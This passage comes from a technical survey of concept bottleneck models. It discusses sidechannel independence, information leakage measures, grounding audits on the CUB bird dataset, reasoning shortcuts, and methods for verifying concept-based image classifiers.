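The neurons add no information beyond what the concepts already determine, but they do part of the predictor's reasoning where the user cannot see it. In bottleneck mode the neurons are constant, and the model again gets only three of the four combinations right, so its independence score cannot exceed 75 percent if all combinations are equally common. A neural predictor would not have needed the sidechannel. Making the predictor more interpretable can therefore make a model rely more on its uninterpretable sidechannel.

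For the same reason, Debot and Marra reject an earlier measure, the completeness score, as a test of representation interpretability. The score compares how much information the concepts give about the answer with how much the concepts and the input give together. The XOR model would score high because its neurons hold no new information, even though its answers come entirely from those neurons.

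### What the score reveals about trained models

The experiments used MNIST-Addition, where the concepts suffice, and CelebA, where they do not. The CelebA models had to predict whether a person is male, young and attractive from the remaining attributes. Debot and Marra trained five of the designs in the table (all except the hybrid post-hoc bottleneck), both for accuracy alone and with a penalty on sidechannel use. The penalized models maximize

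log p(y | c, x) + α · log p(c | x) − β · D

summed over the training data, where D measures how far apart the answer probabilities of the two modes are. A larger β makes the model pay more for any influence the sidechannel has.

Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores. That is unsurprising on CelebA, but it also happened on MNIST-Addition with neural predictors, which could have computed the sum from the digits alone. Training only for accuracy does not favor the concepts over the sidechannel when both work equally well.

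The size of the effect is harder to judge because the two groups of models had different bottleneck modes. Models trained with the penalty each learned a constant value for z. For models trained without it, z was set to an average over the training data. This was often a vector the predictor had not encountered in training, which could have caused some additional disagreement. The low scores still show dependence on the sidechannel, because an unfamiliar vector would not affect a predictor that ignored the sidechannel.

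With the penalty, the neural predictors achieved both high accuracy and high independence on MNIST-Addition. The designs limited to weighted sums could achieve either but not both, as the XOR example would suggest. On CelebA, users can choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher independence score. Two existing methods that encourage models to use their concepts, one of which randomly switches off the sidechannel during training, raised the score less than the penalty did.

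The penalty can reduce accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, the most accurate linear residual model reached 84.94 percent without it and 84.75 percent with it. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed neurons before the penalty was added, while the large weights in the penalized model belonged to concepts such as gray hair. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model on one dataset, and weights are a rough guide to influence because a neuron with large values can matter a lot despite a small weight.

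A set of logic rules can express XOR and digit sums, so CMR should in theory have been able to be both accurate and independent of its sidechannel on MNIST-Addition, but it did not learn rules that achieved this. Debot and Marra then extracted rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, put them in the rulebook and let CMR learn three more. This version was almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of its sidechannel.

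The failure is odd, because CMR had learned exactly the right rules for this task in the 2024 experiments, and applying all of them at once would give the correct sum. It may have happened because Debot and Marra switched off the regularizer that pushes each rule to describe a typical case. If so, CMR's ability to work without its sidechannel depends on a setting whose importance can't be seen from accuracy alone.

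Debot and Marra leave models that also reason from concept to concept, including H-CMR and the Causal CGM, to future work. In their experiments, they also turned every concept score into a yes or no before passing it on, to exclude leakage, which the independence score cannot detect. A plain bottleneck with soft scores has no separate sidechannel to switch off, so its independence score would be 100 percent no matter what its concept scores contain.

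### Extra information inside a concept score

Suppose a knee model gives "bone spurs" a score of 0.95 when the joint space is also narrowed and 0.70 when it is not. Both scores count as "present", so the difference doesn't affect concept accuracy. But the task predictor can use it to infer whether the joint space is narrowed. If the encoder has learned to encode the grade in the spur score, the predictor can recover that too.

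In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show this on synthetic data where the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts holds. They tested different values of λ, the weight of the concept labels in joint training. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and the answer, although concept accuracy was about the same as in a model with hard scores. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of the scores looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

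They measure the effect with mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the model's score and cᵢ the true value. It is positive when the model's spur score reveals more about the grade than the actual presence of spurs does. A second score, for interconcept leakage, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts.

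Parisini and colleagues checked their leakage scores against the accuracy that models lose when the true concept values replace the models' own concept scores. A predictor that relies on leaked information should do badly without it. Two models were both about 99 percent accurate on the concepts and on the task, but the leakage scores distinguished them. With true concept values, one lost no accuracy and the other fell 30 points short of what its type of predictor could achieve.

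Across eight datasets or variants, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for skin-lesion images, where leakage would account for only about a quarter of the variation between models. Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage, but leakage never reached zero in models with soft scores, and very high weights made training worse.

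Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently, as the information that the scores add once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage can be estimated by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. In the invented knee table with two concepts, the true concepts leave 0.58 bits of uncertainty about whether the arthritis is severe. If adding the model's scores reduces that to 0.40 bits, the leakage is 0.18 bits.

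In simulations with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with that amount. They also depended on the choice of classifier, so a small estimate may reflect a weak classifier that failed to find the leaked information. Boosted decision trees gave the most stable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

The two definitions can disagree about the same model. In Parisini and colleagues' example, the two concepts fully determine the answer, so nothing else can add information about it. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is therefore zero even if the first concept's score encodes the answer outright. Parisini and colleagues' measure detects this leakage, but it is computed for one concept at a time and can miss information that only appears when the predictor combines several scores. It can also miss leakage in a poorly learned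 concept, because the information that the concept's score has gained about the answer may be offset by the information it has lost.

Neither measure detects information that reaches the prediction without passing through the concept scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed concepts-task leakage for four designs, with one training run each. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and an energy-based model 0.002. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so leaked information in the concepts would not improve its predictions. A leakage score near zero is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the label from its concepts.

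*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two simpler tests. The first retrains a model with shuffled concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the meaning of the concepts matters. The second checks that accuracy is at least as high with the true concept values as with the values the model predicts. The paper's model showed no leakage on either test, but Parisini and colleagues found that leaky models can also pass the second, so it is a weak guarantee.

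The number of concepts also affects how much the prediction can bypass them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in d-dimensional image embeddings, a number of random concept vectors proportional to d will very probably keep them separable. A layer with many soft scores can therefore preserve accuracy whatever its concepts are called, which helps explain why one of Tapli and colleagues' bottlenecks scored above 85 percent with random strings of letters as concepts. *Concept Flow Models* proposes a tree of small bottlenecks, each with its own concepts. A tree with m decision points would need about m times as many random concepts to have the same effect.

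### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which doesn't penalize scores for containing information beyond their concepts. The component for "bone spurs" could encode the whole x-ray and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the internal score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so all x-rays with spurs get nearly the same score. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain.

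The test for hidden information withheld some known attributes from the concept set, such as wall colour in a simple scene. It then measured how much the model's internal scores reduce uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the concepts reveal. The table gives this reduction as a percentage of total uncertainty, along with task accuracy. "Minimal" is the version with the strongest penalty.

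| Dataset | Hidden information: black box | Plain CBM | Minimal CBM | Accuracy: black box | Plain CBM | Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

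In the first two rows, the concepts contain little information about the object's shape, which the models have to predict, yet the plain CBM is almost always right. It must be encoding the shape in scores labeled as other concepts. Plain CBMs even kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, their scores removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. On CUB and AwA2, the measured amounts of hidden information are small for every model. On CIFAR-10, the strictest penalty removed less than a point of hidden information and lowered accuracy by more than three points relative to the plain CBM. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images, so the minimal CBM reduces hidden information but does not eliminate it.

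The measure also covers only the tested attributes. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, hidden information fell to 2.5 percent while accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The penalty removed most of the information about wall and floor colour, but information about the shape still got through.

Internal scores can also contain information that the predictor never receives. One design in the comparison turns its scores into yes-or-no values before predicting the answer. On MPI3D, its internal scores held as much hidden information as those of the plain CBM, but its accuracy was only 24.2 percent. However, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* points out that yes-or-no values can still identify the species when the labels are species-level.

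### Whether leakage is a defect

Almudévar and colleagues write that the lower accuracy of minimal CBMs should not count against them, since it shows that the predictions rely less on hidden information. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of *Concept Embedding Models*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, and that few people will accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability. A useful model then needs a way to pass on the information the concepts leave out without spoiling the concepts.

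The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the representation keeps everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts.
- Localisation: what a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects that concept.

It encourages this with an extra training loss that measures the model's error when all concepts have their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimizing this loss is equivalent to maximizing sufficiency. The paper gives no such proof for localisation but argues that it should follow, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reusing the concept values supplied in training is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

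The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A leaky residual model with 500 unnamed neurons and the extra loss reached 73.31 percent accuracy, against 47.61 for a strict, independently trained bottleneck. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The paper also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the strict bottleneck. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. The paper questions the view that the strict model is interpretable and the leaky one is not.

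Five large weights do not rule out a large combined effect from 500 small ones. The leaky model is almost 26 points more accurate than the strict bottleneck. If no concept-only predictor can beat the strict bottleneck on these concepts, switching the leaky model to bottleneck mode would have to change its answer on at least a quarter of the photos. The overlap is good evidence that the leaky model uses the concepts sensibly where it uses them, but it does not measure how often they decide the answer.

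Defenders of models with a bypass argue that partial explanations are still useful, and that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete. The first point is fair, since a doctor may be better off with an accurate diagnosis and some of the reasons for it than with a poor diagnosis and all of the reasons. The second seems to confuse explaining a prediction with making a correct one. If a strict bottleneck has a readable predictor, the concepts fully account for its prediction, even when it misidentifies a bird.

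Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. The score would then mislead a clinician about the reason for the recommendation, and correcting it might also change the encoded information about metastases. Localisation is meant to prevent that change, but it does not show the clinician that metastases affected the recommendation.

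In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues say that leakage of information about the answer can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, provided it is well controlled. They consider leakage between concepts always undesirable, because a score for "red" that also reveals whether something is edible no longer means what the user thinks it means.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) is a more technical reply. Espinosa Zarlenga himself co-wrote it, as did Christopher Banerji, who also co-wrote Parisini and colleagues' critique. It proves that the two conditions are not enough, because correcting a wrong concept can increase the expected error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

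A simpler example than theirs shows how correcting a concept can make a right prediction wrong. Suppose any bone spur means severe arthritis, but the spur score detects only large spurs and an unnamed neuron fires only for small ones. The predictor can get every x-ray right by predicting "severe" when either is active. If small spurs are rare, both conditions hold at least approximately. But the score and the neuron are never active together in ordinary training, so training doesn't determine the prediction when they are. If a radiologist notices a small spur and corrects the score to "present", both are active, and the model may switch to "not severe".

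The extra loss from the defence addresses this case by training the predictor on corrected concepts, but only on inputs where every concept is correct. A busy radiologist might check only two out of fifty. On CUB, Verghese and colleagues found that with this loss, correcting all the concepts was safe on average, but correcting only some of them often was not.

The theorem is less alarming for classification, because the unlimited harm requires a numerical answer that can be arbitrarily far off. With a yes-or-no answer, correcting a concept changes the prediction only when the encoder had that concept wrong, so accuracy can't fall by more than the encoder's error rate. Verghese and colleagues add an additional loss that penalizes the model during training whenever correcting one more concept makes its answer worse, but they don't want to eliminate leakage.

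Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a separate variable to their minimal CBM for whatever information the task needs beyond the concepts, so that each concept score can carry only information about its own concept. That variable would be a sidechannel in Debot and Marra's sense. A user could switch it off and count how many predictions change, which is impossible when the extra information is mixed into a concept score such as "bone spurs".

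## Audits of whether a concept score means what its name says

A concept score can be free of leakage and still respond to the wrong part of the image. If a "curved beak" score responds to the colour of the head, any proof about curved beaks is really a proof about head colour. A concept is grounded if its score responds to the evidence a person would use to judge it. None of the proofs, benchmark scores or independence scores described so far test for grounding.

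The most thorough test of grounding is in the October 2026 paper *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. It covers only the CUB dataset, but much of the research on concept-based models relies on that dataset.

### Labels that describe the species instead of the photo

For each CUB photo, one paid online worker recorded which attributes were present and how certain they were. Most concept-based models train on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels for each species. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82 percent of photo-concept pairs. Restricting the audit to annotations that workers had marked as certain removed almost half of the pairs but raised agreement to only 84 percent, so workers' uncertainty does not explain most of the disagreement.

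In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw something that the species label marks as absent, such as plumage that only a minority of the species' photos show. In the rest, the species label marks something as present that the worker did not see, such as the colour of legs that are out of view.

These conflicts make high concept accuracy suspicious. A detector that reported exactly what the workers saw would match the species labels about 82 percent of the time. A perfect detector might do somewhat better, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes. But the plain bottleneck and the concept embedding model in the audit both matched the species labels about 95 percent of the time, which is hard to explain unless they predict what is typical of the species whether or not the photo shows it. The same models matched the workers' annotations about 81 percent of the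 time.

The best of the audit's classifiers that used only the workers' annotations identified the right species in 37.5 percent of photos. The plain bottleneck reached 72.6 percent and the concept embedding model 76.9 percent when trained on species labels.

Legitimate use of the concepts could produce accuracy above 37.5 percent. The annotations contain errors that a good detector would not make. They also record only yes or no, while an image model can estimate how curved a beak is, which is legitimate evidence about the concept. And 37.5 percent is the accuracy of the best of three classifiers trained on a few thousand photos, so another classifier might do better with the same annotations. Accuracy far above 37.5 percent needs an explanation, but it does not by itself show that the concepts were misused.

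### Restricting each score to a small patch

The extra accuracy could come from the concept scores themselves or from information that bypasses them. To distinguish these sources, the audit fitted a linear probe that predicts the species from a trained model's concept scores. For the concept embedding model, the probe was 7.2 points less accurate than the model itself, or 15.3 points when both used per-photo labels. A probe on the model's concept vectors recovered most or all of the difference, so the vectors contained information about the species that was missing from the scores. For the plain bottleneck, the probe on the scores was less than four points below the model.

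The scores therefore contained most of the information about species. To find out how it got there, the audit varied how much of the photo each score could use. In one version, a standard image network computed the scores from the whole photo. In the others, each score came from the single square patch of the 224-pixel-wide photo that best matched the concept. All versions trained only on species labels for the concepts, never on the species itself.

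| What a concept score can use | Species accuracy of the probe | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 72.1% | 95.8% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 42.8% | 90.4% |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 32.0% | 84.0% |
| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 15.9% | 76.2% |

Going from the whole photo to the largest patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five. Much of the information about species in the original scores therefore seems to have come from outside the small area where a person would look for, say, a curved beak. The comparison is not exact, because the patch-based network differs from the standard one in other ways too. Small patches are also at a disadvantage because some shapes and patterns do not fit into them.

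According to the audit, 42.8 percent is close to the 37.5 percent reference. The two figures are less comparable than they appear, because the first comes from a model trained on species labels and the second from per-photo annotations. With per-photo labels, the patch-based model's scores supported only 25 percent.

Training jointly on the species and the concepts put more information about the species back into the scores, confirming a long-standing concern about joint training. In the model with 33-pixel patches, it raised the probe's accuracy from 43 to 55 percent and lowered concept accuracy from 90 to 71 percent.

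Another experiment found that species predictions depended on parts of the concept scores that don't measure the concept. A standard concept score is the product of three numbers: the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the image matches the concept. In a standard bottleneck, the two lengths explained 99.7 percent of the variation in the scores. When the experimenters fixed both lengths, concept accuracy hardly changed, but species accuracy dropped from 39.8 to 3.4 percent.

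### Looking at the head to judge the wing

Patches show exactly which part of the bird produced a score. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts, so the audit could check whether the best-matching patch lay near the part named in the concept. A patch counted as correct if it was within about 34 pixels of that part.

| Part named by the concept | Correct with species labels | Correct with per-photo labels |
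|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species labels predicted many body, wing and tail concepts from the head. This works because the head is a good clue to the species, and if all photos of a species have the same labels, anything that identifies the species predicts every attribute. Per-photo labels made this shortcut less effective, and the model trained on them located bodies and wings more often. It still rarely located tails and legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

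The audit then blurred the part that each concept names and measured how much the score fell. In the patch-based model trained on species labels, the average drop was 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop was 0.76 for head concepts and 0.14 for concepts that name other parts.

The concept embedding model's scores hardly changed when the relevant part was blurred. On a scale from 0 to 1, they fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when a random area was blurred. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases, so the displayed scores are a poor guide to what the model responds to. The small drop does not prove that the model ignores the part, because a probability close to 1 can stay there even if the evidence behind it weakens considerably.

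### Earlier tests, and a case where grounding works

According to the audit, Margeloiu and colleagues had already published heat maps in 2021 in which concepts such as leg colour depended on the whole bird. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested standard bottlenecks with eight different image networks and found that most concepts did not peak near the right body part.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turned the idea into a formal property. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that settles whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if nothing outside this region affects the score. They measure violations in three ways:

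- Adversarial changes: change the pixels outside the region in whatever way moves the score most, and record max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ is the altered image.
- Masking: cover the region of an unrelated concept and see whether the score changes.
- Natural variation: compare the scores of real images in which the concept has the same true value.

Many common models failed these tests, even on simple data without misleading correlations. The adversarial test is perhaps too strict, since tiny malicious changes can fool most neural networks. The masking results on CUB are harder to dismiss. Covering a region changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the region was relevant to the concept.

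Poor grounding can be avoided, however. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the training data. They trained ordinary concept bottleneck models on synthetic pictures of three playing cards, with the identity of each card as a concept and the poker hand as the answer. They then traced each concept score back to the pixels that had raised it. When the cards appeared in many combinations, the correct card typically accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the positive contribution to the score.

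In another version of the dataset, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards, so every straight flush was the two, three and four of hearts. The model then predicted most concepts from the wrong cards, though not all. The four of clubs, for example, was an exception and appeared in several types of hand. Yet concept accuracy was 99.99 percent, slightly higher than in the versions where grounding worked. If three cards always appear together, a model can predict any one of them from another, and this error can't be detected from accuracy on such data.

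### Wrong concepts that satisfy every rule

A reasoning shortcut is a set of wrong concepts that still leads to the right answers. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The model has the correct rule but no labels for the individual digits. If it classifies every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, its answers are always correct.

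If the same encoder reads both digits, it can also do this by reading each digit as any digit, as long as it either keeps odd and even the same for every digit or swaps them for every digit. That allows 2 × 5¹⁰ readings, or about 19.5 million, of which only one is correct.

Shortcuts matter when someone reuses the concepts or relies on a proof about them. Suppose a driving model follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and its encoder labels every pedestrian as a red light. The model always stops when it should. An engineer then adds an exception that lets ambulances pass red lights if there is no pedestrian. A checker can prove that the new rules never let an ambulance drive at a pedestrian, but the model will still drive an ambulance at pedestrians because its concept "pedestrian" is never true.

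Models that also learn their rules can go wrong in more ways. Suppose the training pairs for the sum task are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can learn the concept "is odd" for each digit and subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs. For a 2 followed by a 3, it gives −1, which is wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues work out when training does determine the concepts. They consider a model successful if

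learned concepts = ψ(P(true concepts))

and its rules first undo P and ψ and then apply the true rule. Here P may change the order of the concepts, and ψ may relabel the values of each concept separately, for instance by exchanging yes and no. They count all combinations of encoder and rules that fit the training data, considering only those that make definite predictions, and subtract the successful ones. The remainder is the number of shortcuts. If it is zero, training to a perfect fit recovers the true concepts and rules under these main assumptions:

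- the input always reveals the true value of every concept;
- the true concepts always determine the answer.

Photographs of birds satisfy neither assumption if the concepts describe what is visible in each photo, because legs are often hidden and the annotated attributes do not determine the species. Even when the theorem applies, it does not guarantee that the learned concepts have the right names. A model that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" still counts as successful, so someone has to match the learned concepts to labelled examples. In experiments, both ordinary and rule-based models often learned shortcuts, and combining several standard countermeasures often did not prevent this.

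Most of the models in earlier sections had concept labels, which the theory does not require. Labels rule out many shortcuts, including the digit readings above. But they only specify what a score should be on the training images, not which pixels it should depend on, so scores trained on the labelled playing cards could still depend on the wrong pixels.

### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

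Because human concept labels are expensive, many recent concept bottleneck models are trained on labels from a vision-language model such as CLIP. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and Passerini (2025) tested several leading designs of this kind. On some tasks the automatic labels differed noticeably from those of experts, and concept accuracy was not strongly correlated with concept quality.

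If CLIP provides both the training labels and the test labels, concept accuracy measures how well a model imitates CLIP. Automatic labels, like species labels, can also assign a bird features that are not visible in the photo. Furby and colleagues cite a bird labeled "long tail with white stripes" in a photo where its tail was hidden. According to the CUB audit, Jeon and colleagues found in 2025 that bottlenecks built without human concept labels kept 87 to 90 percent of a concept's score after the image region it refers to was deleted.

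### Showing the evidence behind a concept

Several recent designs aim to make the step from pixels to concepts checkable too. In April 2026, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, proposed defining every concept by a set of pictures. Their model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait.
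2. An encoder compares each part with a fixed list of learned prototypes.
3. Each part takes on the concepts of the prototype that it most resembles.
4. A task predictor uses these concepts, as yes-or-no values, to give the answer.

If only prototypes 4 and 9 represent the concept "blond hair", the model predicts blond hair when some part of the photo resembles one of them. A user can look at the pictures of both prototypes and decide whether they show blond hair. The model recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain anything that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each prototype with the closest part of a training image.

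The model's accuracy was close to that of a plain bottleneck. The difference was at most 0.2 points on coloured digits and on CUB. On CelebA, the model was one point less accurate on the task and almost three points less accurate on the concepts. The prototypes also make labelling errors easier to repair. The experimenters trained the model on digits with some wrong labels, then corrected the labels of the affected prototypes, which raised concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 percent.

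Users can inspect the prototypes to verify that each picture has the right concepts, but this does not verify the comparison in the second step. There, "resembles" means that a neural encoder gives two image parts similar vectors, possibly for reasons a person would not recognize. Colamonaco and colleagues guarantee that once a part has been cut out, the pixels outside it do not influence its concepts. This is useful only if the segmentation isolates the right parts. For CUB, they treated the whole photo as one part, so the guarantee does not establish whether "curved beak" depends on the beak. Adding prototypes improves accuracy but gives the user more pictures to check.

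A month later, *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented a method for locating concepts in medical images. It uses a generator, a network that produces a realistic skin photo or chest x-ray from a list of numbers. An encoder converts a real image into such numbers, and the model predicts the concepts from them. To locate a concept, the method shifts the numbers in the direction that strengthens or weakens it, generates the altered image, and marks the pixels that changed. It repeats this with shifts of different sizes and keeps the areas that change in at least five of them.

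The concepts were about as accurate as those of the best competing models. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of predicted concepts that are correct with the share of real ones the model finds, was 63 percent for skin images and 39 percent for chest x-rays. At 39 percent, the model would often show a doctor the location of a finding that isn't there.

Fang and colleagues support the claim of precise localization with example images but report no localization score, although the skin dataset has annotations showing where each concept appears. The method also assumes that the generator can reproduce the image faithfully and change one concept without changing others. If edema and an enlarged heart usually occur together, strengthening "edema" might also enlarge the heart, and the map would then mark both.

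### A game between provers and a verifier

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) checks a different link, between the concepts and the answer. Its model includes three networks named from the theory of interactive proofs. Merlin selects a few concepts that should help Arthur, the verifier, classify the image correctly, and Morgana selects a few that should mislead it. Arthur receives only the selected concepts, with no information about which network selected them, and either outputs a class or declines to answer. All three networks are trained together, but only Merlin and Arthur are used afterwards.

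Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly with Merlin's selection, so it is the model's ordinary accuracy. Soundness is the share of images for which Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class. COCOLogic, in the table below, is a set of real photographs whose classes follow logical rules.

| Dataset | Black box (ResNet-50) | Linear bottleneck | Neural Concept Verifier: completeness | Neural Concept Verifier: soundness |
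|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 68.6% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 58.8% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The verifier was more accurate than the black box on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but some of that advantage may come from CLIP, which supplies the verifier's concept scores and learned from far more images than those training sets contain. On ImageNet, the verifier was nine percentage points less accurate than the black box.

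There is also a theoretical guarantee. Take all images that share the concept values Merlin selected for one image, and ask how often they agree with it on whether they belong to a given class. The average of this over all images is Merlin's precision. The information that the selection provides about the class is then at least

H(class) − H_b(precision)

where H is uncertainty in bits and H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If half of the images belong to the class and precision is 99 percent, the selection provides at least 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 of the one bit needed.

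Precision is hard to measure directly, so the theory gives a lower limit for it based on Arthur's errors with Merlin and Morgana. The limit requires a bound on certain correlations between concepts, and a Morgana that is strong enough compared with Merlin. A weak Morgana would produce high soundness even if Arthur were easy to fool. Turan and colleagues say that neither condition can in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for the design, not as something their experiments measured.

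Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the step from concept scores to prediction, because the network that computes the scores is fixed and is not part of the game. The guarantee can establish that "wheels" and "metallic" are enough to predict "truck", but not that the "wheels" score responds to wheels. The game also doesn't prevent shortcuts by itself. In one experiment with synthetic objects, the training images contained a misleading cue that was missing from the test images. With no clean training images, Arthur's accuracy fell by 5.2 points between images with the cue and images without it, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary bottleneck with a non-linear predictor. When 1 percent of the training images were clean, Arthur's accuracy fell by 2.3 points and the ordinary bottleneck's by 4.3.

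### Checking one network through another

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces Con_spec, a specification language for image classifiers that have no concept layer. Con_spec can express statements such as "if the model predicts truck, then wheels are more strongly present than wings". To give these statements a precise meaning, they use CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space.

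They first fit a linear translation, z = Mw + d, from the classifier's internal vector w for an image to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of "wheels" is the cosine similarity between z and CLIP's vector for phrases about wheels. Since the classifier's answer and the concept strengths both depend on the image only through w, the checker can ignore the large network that produced w. It searches for a vector that the classifier labels a truck but that gives "wings" a higher strength than "wheels". If the classifier's last step is linear, this search is a linear program. An ordinary solver finished each one in seconds.

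The checker also needs a defined set of vectors to check, because most possible vectors do not correspond to any realistic image. For each class, Mangal and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of the images that the classifier assigned to that class. They tested a ResNet18 classifier on ten classes and found that the properties held only in small regions. Three of the smallest boxes had no violations, but each contained just one point. A violation does not always indicate a classifier error, since even a tight box includes vectors that no real image would produce.

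A successful proof depends on CLIP and on the translation of ResNet18's vectors into CLIP's space. The translation explained about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's vectors. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship and CLIP did not, but the translated vector was also classified as a ship. Mangal and colleagues count this as evidence that the two spaces do not match perfectly. It may also be a good sign, because the purpose is to find out what ResNet18 computed, not what CLIP would have computed.

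The dependence on CLIP is more serious. Mangal and colleagues tested it and found that photos of trucks usually score higher for truck-like concepts than for others, except when one of the concepts compared was "text". This shows that the scores are plausible for typical trucks, but a "wheels" score that responded to the whole truck would pass the same test.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, argue that CLIP's concepts can be ambiguous and may fail to distinguish similar shapes such as circles and octagons. They suggest training small concept detectors on labelled examples, attaching them to the classifier's own layers, and searching for slight changes to an image that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Their position paper does not test this method. A successful search would show that the classifier and its concept detectors are inconsistent,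 but not which of them is wrong.

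## Experiments that intervene on concepts, rules and causal paths

Researchers can test more directly what an answer depends on by changing one of the model's intermediate steps and observing the result. They have corrected wrong concepts, forced concepts to chosen values and added rules. The graph models and CMR mostly respond as their designs predict, but corrections can make predictions worse, especially in models where information bypasses the concepts.

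### Correcting a wrong concept

Suppose the insurer's model fails to detect both a person's smoking and their bronchitis. In a plain bottleneck, correcting "smoker" changes only the surcharge, because the bronchitis score comes straight from the x-ray. In a model that derives bronchitis from smoking, the same correction can also fix the bronchitis score.

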